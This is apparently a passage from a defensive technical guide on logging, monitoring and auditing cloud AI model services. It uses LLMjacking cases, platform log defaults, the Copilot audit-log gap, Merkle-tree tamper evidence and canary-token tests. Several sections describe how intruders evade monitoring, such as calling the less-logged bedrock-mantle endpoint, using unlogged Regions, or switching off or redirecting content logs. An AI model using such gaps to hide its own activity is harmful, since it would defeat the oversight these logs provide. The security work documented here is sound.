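| Step | Limit or alarm that could have acted | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|
| Test call from a home address | A rule accepting the key only from the vendor's network | Key's owner, using addresses supplied by the vendor |
| Sweep of several organisations' keys | An alarm when one address tries many customers' keys | AWS |
| Four quiet days | Automatic expiry, or a new key after a breach warning | Key's owner; the vendor had to send the warning |
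| Trial of every model | A list of permitted models, and an alarm on any other | Key's owner |
| Quota lookup | No permission to view quotas, and an alarm on attempts | Key's owner |
| 800,000 calls | A ban on global routing, a call quota and a spending cap | Key's owner, where AWS offers the control |

The network rule would have taken effect earliest, because both keys had previously been used heavily from the vendor's infrastructure and a call from a home connection was unusual. Such a rule works only if the vendor uses a stable set of addresses. It would not stop an attacker inside the vendor's network, so the intruder who ran a workload on Fireworks' development machines might have passed it.

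The attacker waited four days between the test call and the bulk traffic, so a credential that expired after an hour would have blocked the bulk traffic, though not the test call. If the vendor's systems could renew the credential automatically, the attacker would have needed continued access to those systems.

A spending alarm would have been useless in the quiet period, because even 120 calls a day is only one every 12 minutes, but it would have helped once the flood began. Suppose the owner's application normally made 20,000 calls a day and the owner had set a daily limit of 40,000. At 7 calls a second, the attacker would have reached that limit in roughly an hour and a half, after making about 5% of the calls they eventually made. The limit would also have stopped the owner's application, but that outage would have prompted someone to investigate.

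Ready-made detection rules can miss an attacker who changes the order of the steps. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* alerts when a long-term key requests a list of models and then calls one within 15 minutes. In Case A, the attacker's first test was a direct call to a model, and the trial on the fourth day consisted of calls to the models in turn. If neither included a request for the list, the rule would not have fired. It might have fired later, when another machine mapped which models were available in each region, but the bulk traffic had already started by then.

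The key's owner is responsible for most of the controls in the table but may have been less able to prevent the loss than that suggests, because the vendor lost the key and the owner may not have known for days. Only the vendor could say that its systems had been breached, and the sweep across several organisations was visible mainly to AWS and to security companies that monitor many customers. Wiz chose Case A because it was instructive, so this one example can't show how often stolen keys go unused for days before heavy use begins.

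### What LLMjacking costs and how to detect it

Researchers first documented LLMjacking attacks in mid-2024, according to Sysdig, a cloud security company. The name follows "cryptojacking", in which attackers mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but LLMjacking can run up bills much faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident response business, Mandiant, draws on attacks Mandiant investigated during the year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations.

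These losses are from organisations that called in Mandiant, so they are probably larger than usual. They show how bad an attack can get but can't be used to estimate the average loss.

Resale helps to explain the speed. Criminals pool stolen keys behind gateways, which Google calls "LLM mixers", and sell access. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one such service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a legitimate plan cost $100 to $250. Researchers linked the service to an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one victim with almost $1 million in costs.

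Google's advice includes most of the limits that Case A lacked. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) lists spending caps, quotas for each model, keys restricted by model and usage, and scans of code repositories for exposed secrets. Google also recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which protects the login but not a token the user has already received. UNC6993, a group that Google tracks, set up a page to persuade people to paste in data containing their active access tokens, then used those tokens to get past the login checks.

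Another attacker created service accounts, used each briefly and deleted it, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. Google calls this "burn and rotate". A quota on each account would do little against it, since every new account would start with a fresh quota. The quota has to cover the whole project or organisation, and the creation of an unexpected service account should trigger an alert before the calls begin.

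In several cases the victim had never used the model services that the attacker switched on, so nobody was watching for unusual model traffic. Google therefore wants organisations to treat any unauthorised activation of a model service as a critical security event, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* relays this advice. Such activations are rare in a well-run account and happen before most of the cost is incurred, so they are a better warning sign than a large bill.

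The insurer needs only one fine-tuned model, so it could go further and use an organisation-wide rule to block every other model service in its cloud accounts. A security engineer could then investigate each attempt to activate a blocked service. To trace an attempt to one person or program, the engineer would need an administrative log that shows which account made it, and accounts that are not shared.

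## Logging: what is recorded and who switches it on

The three kinds of log record different information about the claims summariser. The administrative log should show who deployed version 4, who loosened a filter and who gave the contractor a new permission. The access log might show that the gateway called the model at 10:14 on a Tuesday, and the content log might show the model's input and output.

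The insurer might need all three logs to explain a leak. Suppose again that one claimant's illness appears in the summary of another person's claim. If the content log shows the illness in the prompt, the gateway or the retrieval software put the wrong document there. If the prompt doesn't mention the illness, the model probably reproduced it from the fine-tuning data, and the insurer has to retrain the model. The access log would look the same in both cases. The administrative log might show that a new version went live the day before, which would suggest a cause but not prove it.

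Providers' names for their logs don't follow this division. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, AWS records ordinary model calls as "management events", a name that suggests changes to settings. Microsoft has a log called RequestResponse for Foundry, its managed model platform, but Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* warns that Foundry's own logs leave out the inputs and outputs. A customer relying on the name RequestResponse could mistake an access log for a content log.

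### Defaults on three platforms

The table applies the three categories to Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. CloudTrail is the AWS service that records calls made in a customer's account.

| Platform and log | Default | Who can switch it on | Records | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, administrative (CloudTrail) | On | Already on | Changes to models, agents and settings, with caller, time and network address | Prompts and responses |
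| Bedrock, access (CloudTrail) | On for most direct model calls through `bedrock-runtime`; off for agent calls and for `bedrock-mantle` | Customer's staff who manage CloudTrail | Caller, time, model | Prompts and responses |
| Bedrock, content (model invocation log) | Off | Customer's staff with permission to change Bedrock settings | Prompt, response, caller, request number | Network address; all calls through `bedrock-mantle` |
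| Google, administrative (Admin Activity) | On, and nobody can disable it | Already on | Deployments, tuning jobs, changes to endpoints | Model calls |
| Google, access (Data Access) | Off | Customer's project administrators | Caller, network address, model | Prompts and responses; express mode calls |
| Google, content (request-response log) | Off | Customer's staff who can configure the model or endpoint | All or a sample of prompts and responses, with time and delay | Caller and network address; pairs over 10 MB |
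| Microsoft, administrative (activity log and Audit) | Activity log on; Audit not stored | Customer's staff with the Monitoring Contributor role | Resource changes, deployments, permission events | Prompts and responses |
| Microsoft, access (RequestResponse) | Not stored | Same role | Status, delay, model, partly masked network address | Prompts and responses |
| Microsoft, content (API Management) | Off, and needs a separate gateway | Administrator of that gateway | Prompts, responses, model, token counts | Calls that bypass the gateway |

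All three providers leave the content log off by default, so someone on the customer's side has to turn it on. Google Cloud's *Use online inference logging* notes that, for custom-trained models, neither the web console nor the command-line tool can configure the content log. Someone has to send the setting through the API, which is normally a developer's job, even if the security team is the one that wants the log.

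To log prompts and responses on Microsoft's platform, the customer needs API Management, a gateway product. Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* describes a diagnostic setting that sends the gateway's AI logs to storage, and a separate option that adds the prompts and responses. The customer has to turn on both. With only the diagnostic setting, the logs contain model names and token counts (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write) but not the prompts and responses. If the insurer used Foundry, its contractor would probably run this gateway, and would then control the only log of prompts and responses.

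Azure automatically generates Foundry's resource logs, which include Audit and RequestResponse, but customers must route them somewhere before they can save or search them, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. In February 2026, a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum how to find out who had deleted a trained model, apparently for the second time (Jagan S, 2026, *Need check a logs of the document inteeligence*). A moderator explained how to create a diagnostic setting, which could log future deletions, but said that it would not contain old ones.

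### CloudTrail and Bedrock's two endpoints

According to AWS's documentation, CloudTrail logs management events by default at no extra charge, and these include InvokeModel, the basic call to a model, and Converse, a similar call for conversations. Prowler's *CloudTrail logs Amazon Bedrock API calls for security auditing*, which documents a check in a security-scanning tool, states instead that management events do not capture InvokeModel.

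That applies only to the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint. Bedrock has another endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, which accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI's and Anthropic's software uses. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes model calls there as "data events", which CloudTrail does not log unless the customer turns on logging for them, which costs extra. The events also carry a different source name, so an alarm that filters on the usual Bedrock name will miss them even when they are logged.

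An attacker with a stolen key that works on both endpoints could choose `bedrock-mantle`, where calls are less visible. The content log would not record those calls, because it covers only `bedrock-runtime`, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The customer can still see totals for calls, tokens and errors, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle inference using CloudWatch metrics*. A flood of stolen calls would therefore appear as a spike in those totals, without the prompts or the caller's name. If none of the insurer's applications needs `bedrock-mantle`, blocking it would be simpler than monitoring it.

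The default record can also mislead analysts. When a model streams its answer a piece at a time, AWS adds a second event after the last piece, so an analyst who counts every event would report 20,000 calls for 10,000 streamed summaries. Sysdig found that, from July 2024, CloudTrail recorded some failed Bedrock calls as successful, so an investigator could have overestimated what an attacker achieved.

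### Calls that a working log misses

Bedrock's content log is a separate setting in each AWS Region, and AWS can deliver it only to storage in the same account and Region. If the insurer switched the log on only in Frankfurt, it would not record the prompts of a thief who called a model in Oregon. An administrator has to switch the log on in every Region or block the Regions that the insurer doesn't use.

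Size limits keep other calls out of the logs. Bedrock's log entries hold prompts and responses of up to 100 KB each, roughly 16,000 English words. Longer ones go to S3, AWS's file storage service, so an insurer that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, where staff can search them, should expect to lose the text of its longest claims. Google Cloud does not record a request and response that together exceed 10 MB, according to its *Log and share requests and responses*. Scanned invoices could push a claim file past that limit, so the missing records would come from the most complicated claims, where a model has the most documents to confuse.

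On Google Cloud, a customer who already uses the first version of Model Monitoring, which watches for changes in the data, on a custom-trained model's endpoint cannot also switch on the content log there. Custom-trained models also have an access log, which records timing and status. To change that log's setting, the customer must withdraw the model and deploy it again. An insurer that discovered during an incident that this log was off would have to interrupt the service to start it.

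A gateway, a program in front of the model, can also keep activity out of the platform's logs. Microsoft points out that a gateway may answer a repeated question from a cache of earlier answers, so the model receives no call and the platform has nothing to log. An application may also send one user's question to several models, and none of their logs would show how the answers were combined. Microsoft recommends logging at the gateway for these reasons, although a gateway can record only what passes through it.

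Someone could also turn the content log off. On Bedrock, this would leave an entry in the administrative log, since AWS records such setting changes as management events. Google's documentation is less clear. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists the operations that its permanent administrative log covers. The list includes changes to an endpoint, where the content log for a fine-tuned model is set, but not `setPublisherModelConfig`, the operation that switches the log off for a model straight from the catalogue. That operation may still be logged and just be missing from the list. A customer can check by switching the log off in a test project and looking for the entry.

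### Joining the logs after a leak

On Google's platform, the insurer would have to combine three logs to connect a summary with a person. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* confirms that the access log identifies the caller but omits the text, which is in a separate content log that doesn't identify the caller. The caller is always the gateway, so the insurer also needs the contractor's log to identify the handler. For one leaked summary, the three logs might look like this.

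| Log | Who holds it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Content log | Insurer | A summary that mentions the wrong person's illness, returned at about 10:14:41 after 9 seconds |
| Access log | Insurer | A call from the gateway's service account at 10:14:32 |
| Gateway log | Contractor | Priya's request for a summary of claim 5512 at 10:14:32 |

Google gives each row of the content log a request number but does not mention a matching number in its description of the access log, so an investigator may have to match entries in the two logs by time. The time in the content log is roughly when the response came back, so they have to subtract the delay to find when the call began.

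How well matching by time works depends on traffic. Suppose handlers request 2,000 summaries at random moments over an eight-hour day, or one every 14.4 seconds on average. If the clocks agree to within a second either way, the investigator has to consider a two-second window. The chance that at least one other call falls inside it is 1 − e^(−2/14.4), or about 13%. With a million calls spread over 24 hours, the same window would contain about 23 other calls, and matching by time would not work.

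Storing the gateway's request number beside each handler's name, and including it in the request the gateway sends to Google, would remove the guesswork. The content log keeps the full request, so it would also contain the number. Google Cloud also offers a metadata log that records custom headers, which are short labels sent with a request. Putting the same number in a header would link the token counts and timings to the handler.

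Bedrock makes the job easier because its content log includes the caller's identity and a request number, and the calling program can add its own tags. The gateway could put the handler's staff number in a tag. Journey of the Geek's *Generative AI in Azure for the Generalist*, a practitioner's blog, describes an identifier that Azure returns with each response and also records in its diagnostic log. The same log identifies the calling program if it signs in with Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service.

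A number can link only records that exist, so the insurer could not complete the chain if nobody had enabled Google's access log before the leak, if the content log had skipped the call, or if the contractor had kept no names. If the platform recorded a call from the gateway's account but the gateway has no matching request, someone else may have used the gateway's credential. The insurer could compare the two logs every night and investigate any call that appears only in the platform's log.

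### What sampling leaves out

Google lets customers log a fraction of calls to save money. If the platform selects each call independently with probability p, one call escapes the log with probability 1 − p. For k calls, the separate probabilities multiply:

P(all k calls escape) = (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 20, the result is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

| Calls made | 1% logged | 10% logged | 50% logged |
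|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% escape entirely | 90% | 50% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | Practically never |

Logging a sample of calls can reveal large-scale misuse, but it is a poor way to investigate a single complaint. The attacker who made about 800,000 calls on a stolen Bedrock key would have left around 80 prompts in a log that kept only one call in 10,000. If a claimant objects to one summary, however, a 10% sample will lack it nine times out of ten, and the insurer would have to log 95% of calls to have a 95% chance of finding it.

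An intrusion is also easier to detect than to reconstruct. If an intruder made 20 calls, a 10% sample would contain two of them on average. The insurer would know that something had happened but would have to guess what the intruder asked for in the other 18, and so which claimants to warn.

The formula fails if the selections are not independent. For example, a gateway might select one user in ten and log all of that user's calls. If an intruder made 20 calls, the gateway would log either all of them or, 90% of the time, none. The insurer would do better to log every call that involves medical records and sample the rest.

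### What a million calls a day would cost to store

Logging everything for six months takes less storage than might be expected. Assume that each record is 20 KB, enough for a prompt of a few pages, a short response and the accompanying details. Six months is about 182.5 days, so:

1,000,000 calls × 182.5 days × 20 KB = 3,650 GB

If every prompt and every response reached Bedrock's limit of 100 KB, the total would be ten times larger, or 36.5 TB. AWS compresses the files it writes to S3, so they should take up less space than that.

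Prices depend on the provider, the region and the type of storage, so it is best to keep them as variables. Let a be the price of taking in one gigabyte and b the price of storing it for a month. The store fills steadily and is half full on average, which makes 1,825 GB over six months, or 10,950 gigabyte-months:

Cost of the first six months = 3,650a + 10,950b

If a is $0.50 and b is $0.02, round figures chosen for illustration, the cost is $1,825 plus $219, or about $2,000. Most of that is the charge for taking in the data, so the choice between a searchable log service and plain file storage may matter more than how long the customer keeps the records. Searching and reviewing them would cost extra.

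At 2,000 summaries a day, the insurer would need only 7.3 GB and would pay about $4 on the same assumptions, so cost is a weak reason for it to leave the log off or record only a sample of calls. Cost matters more for a company with very heavy traffic or very long prompts, and Google Cloud suggests disabling inference logs to save money when calls arrive at a high rate.

### What to record when an agent does the work

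Besides answering prompts, an agent calls tools, passes work to other agents and sometimes asks a person to approve a step. In the earlier example, the records agent might have opened the wrong person's file just because two digits were in the wrong order.

| Event | What to record | Entry in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Person, task and claim | Priya asks for a settlement on claim 5512 |
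| Hand-off | Sending agent, receiving agent and instructions | The claims agent asks the records agent for the history on 5512 |
| Tool call | Tool, parameters and identity used | The records agent searches for file 5521 |
| Tool result | Document returned, or a reference to it | The search returns another claimant's file |
| Human decision | Proposal, decision and any change | Priya rejects the proposed payment |

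A log that kept only tool names would show a successful file search. If the log also includes the parameters, an investigator can see that the claim number changed between the hand-off and the search. Every entry for a task should also carry the same task number, or the investigator will have to match the two agents' entries by time.

Logs should record human overrides separately, because an agent's final action may differ from what it proposed. If Priya reduces a payment from €9,000 to €4,000, the insurer needs both amounts to know whose judgment the claimant is disputing. Recording how long she spent on the decision is also useful, because a handler who approves 200 proposals in a row within two seconds of each is probably not checking them.

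Google's *BigQuery Agent Analytics plugin for ADK* logs the activity of agents built with its Agent Development Kit. It records where each tool call went, including calls to other agents, and logs requests for credentials, confirmation and user input as separate event types.

Default logging for agents is limited. According to Google Cloud's *Set up monitoring*, an environment variable turns on an agent's traces (step-by-step records of its run) and logs, so the person who configures the agent decides whether to record them. One of Google's deployment tools automatically turns on a prompt-and-response log for deployed agents, but it keeps only metadata, not the text. On Bedrock, CloudTrail treats agent calls, searches of document collections and guardrail checks as data events, which are off by default even on the endpoint where ordinary model calls are logged. If several guardrails check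 the same text, AWS does not record in the event which guardrail produced each finding.

Agent logs can also fail without anyone noticing. Earlier versions of Google's plugin could silently drop every row when writing to a dataset outside the United States, such as one in the EU. Google has corrected this and added counters that show how many records the plugin lost and why, but somebody still has to connect those counters to an alarm. A simple test is to run a known task every day and check that all of its steps appear in the log.

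Sampling each call separately is especially damaging here. If a task has five steps and the system logs each one independently with probability 0.1, the chance of logging all five is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. The system should instead sample whole tasks, logging either every step or none.

### Why content logs stay off, and what can be done

For some years, logging prompts and answers was technically difficult. The blog Journey of the Geek recounts how Azure customers first sent prompts to a monitoring tool that cut off long ones, then wrote custom code that broke when chatbots began to stream their answers. Most of the blogger's customers either left logging to each application's developers or did without it. Microsoft's gateway can now record streamed text, which largely removes the obstacle on Azure.

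Privacy is the strongest remaining reason against logging content. A content log of the claims summariser would be a second collection of medical reports, and it would also show what each handler asked. Bedrock lets customers choose which types of data to log, so the insurer could reduce what it copies by keeping text and leaving out images of scanned documents. The gateway could also log only the instructions, the summary, and a reference to each document in the claims system with the document's hash, as long as the claims system keeps the version the model read.

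Another option is to remove names before storage, but if the log replaces every name with "[PERSON]", nobody can tell when a summary has attributed one claimant's illness to another. Replacing each claimant's name with a consistent code preserves the distinction. A small group could hold the key that links codes to names and use it only for an approved investigation.

Companies whose prompts contain details of unreleased products, legal advice or source code may also not want a contractor or their own cloud administrators to read them. Encrypting the log with a key that those people cannot use is a better solution than keeping no log. AWS supports customer-managed encryption keys for both of its log destinations. Prompts can also include passwords that a user or an agent has pasted in. A filter should remove these before storage, because an investigator rarely needs the actual password.

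A company that leaves its own content log off may still have its prompts recorded elsewhere. For some advanced models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on Google's platform, Anthropic requires customers to share prompts and responses so that its safety staff can look for abuse. Once the customer accepts the terms and enables sharing, Google Cloud sends them to Anthropic in real time, even if the customer's own log is off. After a leak, an insurer that used one of these models could find that Anthropic had the medical report and the summary, while the insurer's own investigators had neither.

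## Audit: whether the records can be trusted and who checks them

If the insurer's own logs survive a leak, the insurer may still have to convince a claimant, a regulator or a court that they are accurate. One purpose of an audit is to help it do so. In an audit, someone independent of the people whose actions are recorded checks the records against a stated requirement.

Logging creates the records. In monitoring, staff or software watch new entries for signs of trouble so that somebody can react. An auditor usually checks later whether the organisation did what it was supposed to do. Suppose the insurer requires a second person to approve every new version of the claims summariser. The administrative log records each deployment, and a monitoring alarm might go off if a version goes live at three in the morning. The auditor checks whether each deployment from the past quarter has a matching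 approval.

An employee of the insurer could audit the data team's deployments, as long as that person neither works in the team nor reports to its manager. The contractor's technician shouldn't audit the gateway's log, because some of the entries are about the technician.

An auditor can rely on a log only if it has three properties.

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
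| Completeness | The log contains every event it should | A claim file exceeds the size limit, so the platform doesn't record the prompt |
| Integrity | The entries still match what the system first wrote | An intruder deletes the entries for one night |
| Availability | The investigator can get the log and read it in time | The contractor has already deleted it, or refuses to hand it over |

### A file summary that left no trace

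On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that entries were missing from the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, even though the log was on. He was trying to trigger entries because Pistachio was developing a product that used them. In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman explains that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally recorded that Copilot had accessed the file on the user's behalf. If the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still wrote the summary, but the log did not show the file.

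The trick worked on any file, including those the user had never opened through Copilot. Copilot is meant to fetch only documents that the user already has permission to open, so the flaw removed evidence without giving users new access. The missing evidence matters most when an insider misuses legitimate access. Korman gives the example of an employee who takes files before leaving to start a competitor. The employee may have been allowed to open the files, so the employer's case would depend on showing which ones they opened and when.

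Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft. On 10 July he noticed that Copilot's behaviour had already changed, although according to Microsoft's tracking page, staff were still trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish on 18 August.

Korman then asked for a public CVE number for the flaw. Microsoft replied that it gives CVE numbers to fixes that require customers to act, and that it would install this one automatically. heise's *AI assistant* points out that Microsoft had promised about a year earlier to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do. When Korman objected, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy.

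According to Korman, Microsoft said on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers either. His account is the main source for these exchanges, so the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* uses the word "reportedly" when describing Microsoft's decision.

Microsoft's first reason makes sense only for a flaw that a patch removes completely. A patch cannot restore log entries that the software never wrote, so customers still needed to mark their older logs as incomplete and reopen any investigation that had cleared somebody because the log showed no access. Some might also have searched users' stored Copilot prompts for the missing requests, if their retention periods were long enough. More of those prompts would have expired with each month that Microsoft gave no notice.

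The gap may have lasted for more than a year. According to heise, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Anyone who watched his talk could have exploited the gap for the next 11 months.

The log was on, so checking the settings would not have revealed the flaw. An auditor has to perform known actions and check that each one appears in the log, as Korman did in effect. The tests should vary, because a hundred ordinary summary requests would all have been logged. At the insurer, an auditor could request summaries of very long claims, scanned documents and claims in other languages, then have a colleague try to get a summary without leaving a record.

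### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A log that is complete when the system writes it can lose entries later. A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes so that such changes can be detected. The hash function, H, is the same kind used for weights files and produces 32-byte results.

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are entries and ‖ means "joined to", then:

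- h₁ = H(e₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

Editing e₂ changes h₂ and every hash after it. Deleting an entry or swapping two has the same effect. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the insurer has to regularly send the latest one to someone the intruder cannot reach, such as its auditor. If the auditor holds Monday's final hash, nobody can rewrite Monday's entries without causing a mismatch.

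Checking one old entry in a hash chain is slow. The auditor has to recompute every later link to connect the entry to the latest hash, which could take a million steps and require access to a million records about other people.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the work by hashing the entries in pairs. With four entries, the calculation is:

- First level: a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄)
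- Second level: p = H(a ‖ b), q = H(c ‖ d)
- Root: r = H(p ‖ q)

The auditor needs to keep only the root, r. To prove that e₃ is in the log, the insurer gives the auditor e₃, its position and two hashes, d and p. The auditor computes c from e₃, then q from c and d, then r from p and q. If the result equals the stored root, e₃ was in the log in that form when the auditor received the root.

A log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. At 2,000 summaries a day, the insurer would write 2^20 (1,048,576) entries in about 17 months. A log of that size needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

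A short proof also helps with privacy. The insurer could show a court the record of one claimant's summary without revealing anybody else's, because the other 20 values in the proof are only hashes. But anyone could guess a short entry such as "claim 5512, approved" and test the guess by hashing it, so the log should add a long random value to each entry before hashing. If the insurer later has to erase somebody's medical details, it can delete the text and the random value but keep the hash, and the rest of the tree can still be verified.

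These structures have several blind spots:

- They cannot reveal an event that nobody wrote down. Copilot's log could have had a perfect Merkle tree and still lacked the files.
- They preserve a false entry as faithfully as a true one. If the gateway records the wrong handler's name, the proof will confirm that the wrong name is in the log.
- They do not protect entries written since the last root went to the auditor. With a daily root, an intruder has up to a day to make changes.
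- They show that an entry has changed but not what it used to contain.

A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of a log and give different auditors different roots. The auditors would find out only by comparing roots, which is a reason to publish them.

### Keeping logs in a separate account

Because a hash cannot bring back a deleted record, the insurer also needs a copy that an intruder cannot delete. If the logs are in the same cloud account as the summariser, an intruder with administrator rights there can use the model and then erase the evidence. Sending the logs to a second account with its own administrators is safer. The summariser's account should be able to add entries there but not change or remove them. A retention lock can stop even the second account's administrators from deleting anything before a set date.

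This takes an extra step on Amazon's Bedrock. AWS delivers the content log only to storage in the same account and Region as the model, so the insurer has to copy each file onwards automatically. An intruder can alter a file until it has been copied, so copying every few minutes is much better than copying every night.

Separate accounts help little if the same people administer both. The insurer's security team should run the log account, and its data team should run the model. A company too small to divide the work could at least send its logs' root hashes to an outside accountant, who doesn't need to understand them to store them.

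### When someone switches off the content log

An intruder may turn off the content log first so that it doesn't record what they do next. On Bedrock, that change appears in CloudTrail, AWS's administrative log. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* describes a detection rule that searches CloudTrail every five minutes for two operations. `DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` turns the content log off, and `PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration` replaces its settings.

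The replacement can be harder to notice, because the content log still appears to be on. An intruder can use it to send new entries to a storage location that the security team doesn't watch. Elastic also warns that the entries could go to storage the attacker controls. AWS restricts where it delivers the log, so this storage would have to be inside the victim's own account, but an intruder with broad permissions could create a new location there and read the prompts from it.

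Some alerts will come from planned work, since an engineer moving the log to cheaper storage uses the same operation. Elastic advises checking whether the person is an approved administrator with a change request, and looking for earlier attempts to view the logging settings and for model calls after the change. It also recommends limiting both operations to a few administrative roles.

Suppose somebody switches off the insurer's content log at 02:00 and restores it at 02:30. The administrative log shows both changes and the account that made them, and the access log might show 400 model calls in between. The insurer cannot recover the prompts, but it knows how many are missing and whose credential was used. It can also assume that whoever made the calls wanted to hide them.

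The rule detects changes, so it will miss a content log that nobody switched on, such as one in a Region the insurer has never used. It also depends on CloudTrail, which an intruder with enough rights could tamper with first. A daily check of the current setting, followed by a test prompt that should appear in the log, would catch both problems.

### Retention periods and other people's copies

Even a complete and unaltered log is useless to an investigator who can't get it, and the most common obstacle is probably an expired retention period. The EU requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but problems can take longer than that to surface. For example, a claimant may learn only in a lawsuit, a year after the decision, that a summary left out an old injury. When Anthropic searched its records for test models that had reached real systems, the earliest incident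 it found was about six months old.

The insurer can set a different retention period for each log. The administrative log contains few personal details and takes up little space, so the insurer could keep it for several years. It has more reason to delete the content log sooner. It also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as somebody suspects a leak, because otherwise the system may erase the evidence while managers discuss whether to investigate.

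The contractor, the platform provider or the model vendor may hold other copies, but the insurer can see them only if those companies agree or a court orders them to share them. Logs may also be lost if a supplier goes out of business. The contract should therefore state how quickly the contractor must hand over its log, and in what format. An auditor can test the clause by asking for one day's entries and timing the reply.

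Notion's response to the breaches at Fireworks AI, which ran models for it, shows how deleting data as a precaution can make an investigation harder. According to Notion, Fireworks reported on 2 November 2026 that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks said that customer data might also be involved, and Notion had to wait until 8 November for Fireworks to confirm which data was involved.

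Deleting the data was sensible because intruders might still have been in the system. But a customer that deletes data without keeping a copy may have to rely on its supplier for a list of what was there. If it has time, it should make a sealed copy first.

### Agreements to keep nothing

Many customers ask their providers for zero data retention, which means the provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. This is attractive to an insurer that handles medical reports, for example. However, the provider then can't help to reconstruct a leak, and the customer's own content log may be the only one.

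The provider may also break its promise not to keep data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Fireworks had contractually assured Notion that it would keep no data. Notion's investigation found that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used." Cornelißen points out that zero retention is a contractual promise and does not technically prevent the provider from keeping data.

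The promise may also cover less than a customer assumes. Notion's own zero-retention commitment to its enterprise customers applied only to requests sent to model providers, not to features for which Notion had to store chats. One such feature was Insights, which shows administrators how their staff use AI. Notion used Fireworks to classify chats for Insights, and the stolen transcripts came from that classification work.

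At Fireworks, the protection depends partly on an account-wide zero-retention setting. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports that this setting is off by default. Turning it on blocks file uploads and batch jobs that need storage, but earlier batch files remain until the customer deletes them. Fireworks says that its ordinary inference service keeps nothing by default and that the attack did not affect it. Its update does not discuss Notion, so it remains unclear how the transcripts came to be stored.

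An outsider can test such a promise without seeing the provider's systems. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos sent two million prompts containing canary tokens to AI services. Each prompt included a unique web address and fake AWS keys that led to an empty account (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Nobody had a legitimate reason to use them. When someone did, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read and which route the prompt had taken.

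They found breaches at three or more providers, and none of the three knew about its breach until Dragos contacted it. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) adds that in two of the cases the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thieves were apparently copying traffic as it arrived. A provider can therefore store nothing, as promised, and still have the data stolen. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports a different problem, in which resellers read prompts and passed them to companies that should not have seen them.

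OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that, in response to the test, the company dropped three of the providers behind its gateway and stopped listing 125 endpoints as eligible for zero retention, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties.

A canary can prove that somebody read a prompt, but a prompt may have been read even if its canary is never triggered. A thief who wanted only the medical reports, for example, might ignore the AWS keys. The insurer could still put a few invented claims through its summariser, each with a web address that appears nowhere else. If someone visited one of the addresses, the insurer would know that a prompt had leaked and roughly when.

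### The files that 302.ai left open

A company that keeps its logs has to protect them. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, an intermediary that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left a Microsoft Azure storage area open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that it held 17.6 million files, and that images, video and audio made up most of the data.

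More than 144,000 of the files were chat logs containing prompts, responses, the model used, the time and the number of tokens used, which is close to what an investigator would want from a content log. Some also included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves. At least another 26,000 compressed files held conversation data, including attachments. Some of the logs came from a customer-support chatbot, so people who had written to an ordinary company could have had their messages stored by an intermediary they had never heard of.

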